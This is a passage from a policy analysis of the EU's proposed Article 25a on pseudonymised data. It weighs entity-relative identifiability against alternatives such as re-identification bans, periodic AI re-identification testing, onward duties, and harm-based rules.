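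Article 25a would therefore put the relative test into legislation without the most disputed clause in the Commission's proposal. According to Cornelißen, it could still be weaker than the judgment in one respect. The Court treats data as personal on transfer if it "cannot be ruled out" that the next holder can identify someone. If the final text instead requires that the next holder can identify someone, a seller could argue in its defence that it didn't know what the buyer was capable of.

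Reports conflict on how Germany voted. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, whereas *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group noyb, refers to Germany's support. Rudl's account is more specific and cites government sources. Germany's reported complaints were about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is weak evidence of its view of Article 25a.

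### Parliament has not decided

The European Parliament's two lead committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, explains that the draft left the Commission's definition unchanged because it contained only what the two lead negotiators, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, could agree on quickly. Both have indicated that they will seek changes to the definition. Members filed more than 1,000 amendments to the package by the July deadline.

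Rudl and Barczentewicz both expect Parliament's position no earlier than February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission cannot start until Parliament has adopted one, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. As of December 2026, Article 25a is therefore one side's opening position, and the existing test still applies. Campaigners have kept up their criticism. On 5 November ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek open-technology organisation, objected in *«Απλούστευση» με τίμημα τα δικαιώματά μας* (2026) that the governments had kept changes that strike at the core of privacy rights.

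### The case for an entity-by-entity test

Supporters argue mainly from legal certainty. Suppose a university holds coded blood test results from a hospital, with no key and no other source of names. It can't answer a patient's request for their data, because it doesn't know which results are theirs. It can find out whether its own staff and systems could identify patients more easily than it can find out whether every later recipient could. A test limited to its own means would let it share the results with another university without first investigating that university's other databases. More sharing of this kind would help medical research, with little risk if both universities lack the means to identify patients.

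The law firm Noerr also considers the relative approach right in principle, and says the governments missed an opportunity by dealing only with pseudonymisation. ICLE objects more broadly that the GDPR has become a "law of everything". If almost any information can be traced to somebody, almost every organisation has to justify, document and secure almost everything it holds. Regulators with limited staff then have to supervise trivial and dangerous uses under the same law, and companies gain little by pseudonymising data because their obligations stay the same.

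Cheap re-identification strengthens this objection, since the existing definition now covers more prose than it did. But that doesn't mean the definition should be narrower, because scientists need legal protection for records such as an interview that an agent can trace to them by name for $4.

Barczentewicz supports the Commission's definition but thinks its importance is "easy to overstate", because the EDPB accepted the relative approach in its July guidelines. He thinks businesses need a set of concrete safeguards and a strong presumption that anyone who adopts them is outside the GDPR. Under the Commission's proposal, compliance with an implementing act would be only one element in the assessment. He prefers an amendment by the Polish MEP Piotr Müller that moves towards a presumption.

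A presumption would give holders certainty, at least for tables, where a fixed standard can work for years. For prose, it would have the same fault as the American list of 18 identifiers. If an implementing act had approved entity masking in 2024, holders who used masking could still rely on the presumption today, although masking does little to stop the best current models from re-identifying people. The Commission could reduce this problem by giving each set of criteria an expiry date or leaving free text out of the presumption.

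### The case against it

An entity-by-entity test makes evasion easier. A company could keep the key in one subsidiary and have another analyse the coded records for its own purposes. The second subsidiary would claim that the records are not personal in its hands, and under the Commission's clause it could sell them on the same basis. The governments' text addresses part of this problem by covering the sale and by keeping service providers under the GDPR. A regulator would still have to establish that the second subsidiary couldn't ask the first for names, because the Court treated such a request as a means of identification in *IAB Europe*.

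Enforcement would also be harder because whether data are personal depends on facts that only the holder knows: its staff, its other data, its software and its access rules. Someone who asks for a copy of their data may be told that the data are not personal for this organisation, and they can hardly challenge this without knowing what else it holds. An organisation could even avoid learning what it is capable of. If the test depended on whether a holder is "in fact" able to identify people, as Noerr puts it, a holder could try to stay outside the law by not subscribing to an agent. The Commission's wording is less open to this because it refers to means reasonably likely to be used.

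Opponents of the new definition also point to changing technology. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the definition's removal. It warned that pseudonymised datasets remain identifiable as holders correlate, enrich and share them. The linkage experiments support this concern, since every additional dataset or public page gives a model more to compare.

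Keeping the current definition would not by itself address this concern, because the Court has already interpreted it as setting a relative test. The regulators' objections are strongest against the clause on later recipients and the Commission's power to set criteria, which would both remove existing protection.

### Where AI appears in the debate

AI is prominent in the dispute over the omnibus, but mostly as something that companies want to train on personal data. Both noyb and Rudl concentrate on a proposed provision that would let companies rely on their legitimate interests for AI training. Cornelißen connects Article 25a with AI to advise companies that buy pseudonymised training data. In the public statements issued with their Joint Opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) oppose the new definition because of the Court's case law and the loss of protection for individuals. EDRi's point about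 enrichment concerns re-identification but does not depend on language models.

The debate has mostly been about coded tables and AI training. The exception among the main documents is the EDPB's July guidelines, which expect agentic AI to make re-identification cheaper, but these came five months after the Joint Opinion. Legislators therefore have to choose between definitions that will determine how the law treats searchable prose, with little discussion of it to draw on.

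### Banning re-identification

A law could keep the definition of personal data unchanged and forbid re-identification. Some EU laws already do this. Article 61(3) of the European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in 2025, forbids people who receive health data under the regulation from re-identifying patients or trying to. The rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029 for most kinds of data, and users will work in secure environments from which they can take only non-personal results. The Data Governance Act of 2022 contains a similar ban for people who reuse protected data from public bodies.

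These bans apply to known users, who could lose a permit or an agreement. In the health data system, the secure environment also lets the authorities see what users do. A general ban would cover anonymous people who have downloaded a file and whom nobody monitors. It would do little about names that an agent produces without being asked. Unless it had an exemption like the UK's for people testing anonymisation, it would also deter the researchers who discover that a dataset is unsafe.

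A general ban could also reduce protection by accident. The EDPB normally disregards means of re-identification that the law prohibits, so a ban on all re-identification might make far more data legally anonymous, which would end the holder's duties to secure and delete them. The legislator could prevent this by stating that the ban doesn't count in deciding whether data are anonymous.

### Testing again at intervals

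Another proposal is to require holders to repeat their assessment, which the EDPB currently only recommends. At $1 to $4 per attempt, testing all 1,104 SRB comments every three months for five years would cost a modest $22,000 to $88,000 or so, plus the time spent checking the results. A small charity might find that too much but could share the cost with other holders of the same data.

Testing at fixed intervals is a poor fit for how the risk changes. Models can improve noticeably within two months, so an annual test could be out of date for most of the year. A single publication can also make one person identifiable at any time. A better rule would require a new test when a much stronger model comes out and before any onward transfer.

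A successful re-identification test also produces the names of people in the text, so only someone who already holds the key, or an independent team that reports back to them, can run it without giving the recipient new means of identification. Testing helps only people whose data someone can still withdraw, so it does not help those whose data has already been published.

### Duties that stay with the data

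The law could instead impose a few duties on everyone who holds data derived from personal data, even if they cannot identify anyone. These duties might include keeping the data secure, deleting them when the original controller reports a new risk, sharing them only with recipients bound by the same duties, and not trying to identify anyone. California already requires contracts that pass some of these duties from one recipient to the next.

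Such duties would help the consultant whose comments become personal in November because of a new model. The original controller, which has the key, would run the tests and notify the consultant, who would delete or return the affected comments. Nobody would need to decide which day the comments became personal. The consultant would also avoid duties it can't perform, such as contacting people it doesn't know.

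The duties are hard to apply to long chains of recipients. After four or five transfers, the controller may not know who has a copy, and the last holder may not know where the data came from. A regulator also couldn't check that everyone who downloads a public file complies. The duties suit controlled sharing, where access logs and named contacts already exist, but they would burden holders of harmless tables. A law could exempt data that meet all three of the EDPB's criteria, which most tables of grouped counts could meet but most prose could not.

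### Treating detailed prose as personal

A legislator could presume that detailed free text is personal data for every holder unless someone shows otherwise. A recipient that has never tested a set of interviews may now assume they are anonymous, but would then have to treat them as personal data. The results on editing support this caution, since even AURA left some speakers identifiable.

The "law of everything" objection is strongest for text that nobody has managed to trace, and the presumption would cover a lot of it. Wen and Li found no match for the great majority of Anthropic's interviews, although some of the interviewees may be identifiable by other means. An archive that wanted to share such interviews would need a legal basis for each use, and researchers might lose access to material that puts few people at risk.

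Defining "detailed" would be hard. A definition based on length would fail, because Claude recognised Kelsey Piper from 125 words, while a long complaint about a bank's valuation may reveal nothing about its writer. The law could refer instead to accounts of someone's own work, health or life, which agents have traced most often. The law would also have to let holders rebut the presumption by testing, or the SRB's 1,104 comments would be personal data for Deloitte whatever they contained.

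### Rules based on harm

The most radical alternative would regulate what data holders do to people, whether or not the data identify them. This would cover some cases that the present test misses. For example, an employer who traces an anonymous complaint to a team of five has not identified anyone, but may treat all five worse. A harm-based rule could forbid that, and its scope would not change each time a company released a better model.

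Its weakness is that compensation can come long after the harm. The Greek scientist in *OC v Commission* waited more than five years for it, with the accusation still attached to her name. Harm is also difficult to predict. A hospital that shares a note about a patient's drinking can't know whether the patient's employer will ever see it. To estimate the danger in advance, the hospital has to ask how likely someone is to identify the patient, which is the question the rule was meant to replace.

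A narrower version would keep identifiability but let the tolerated risk depend on the possible harm. A 1 per cent chance of identification might be acceptable for a remark about swimming but far too high for one about addiction. The EDPB's draft already considers the effect on a person under No Inference, but not in its general test. Tying the tolerated risk to harm would direct testing towards the people whom identification could harm most, but it would add another judgement on which holders and regulators could disagree.
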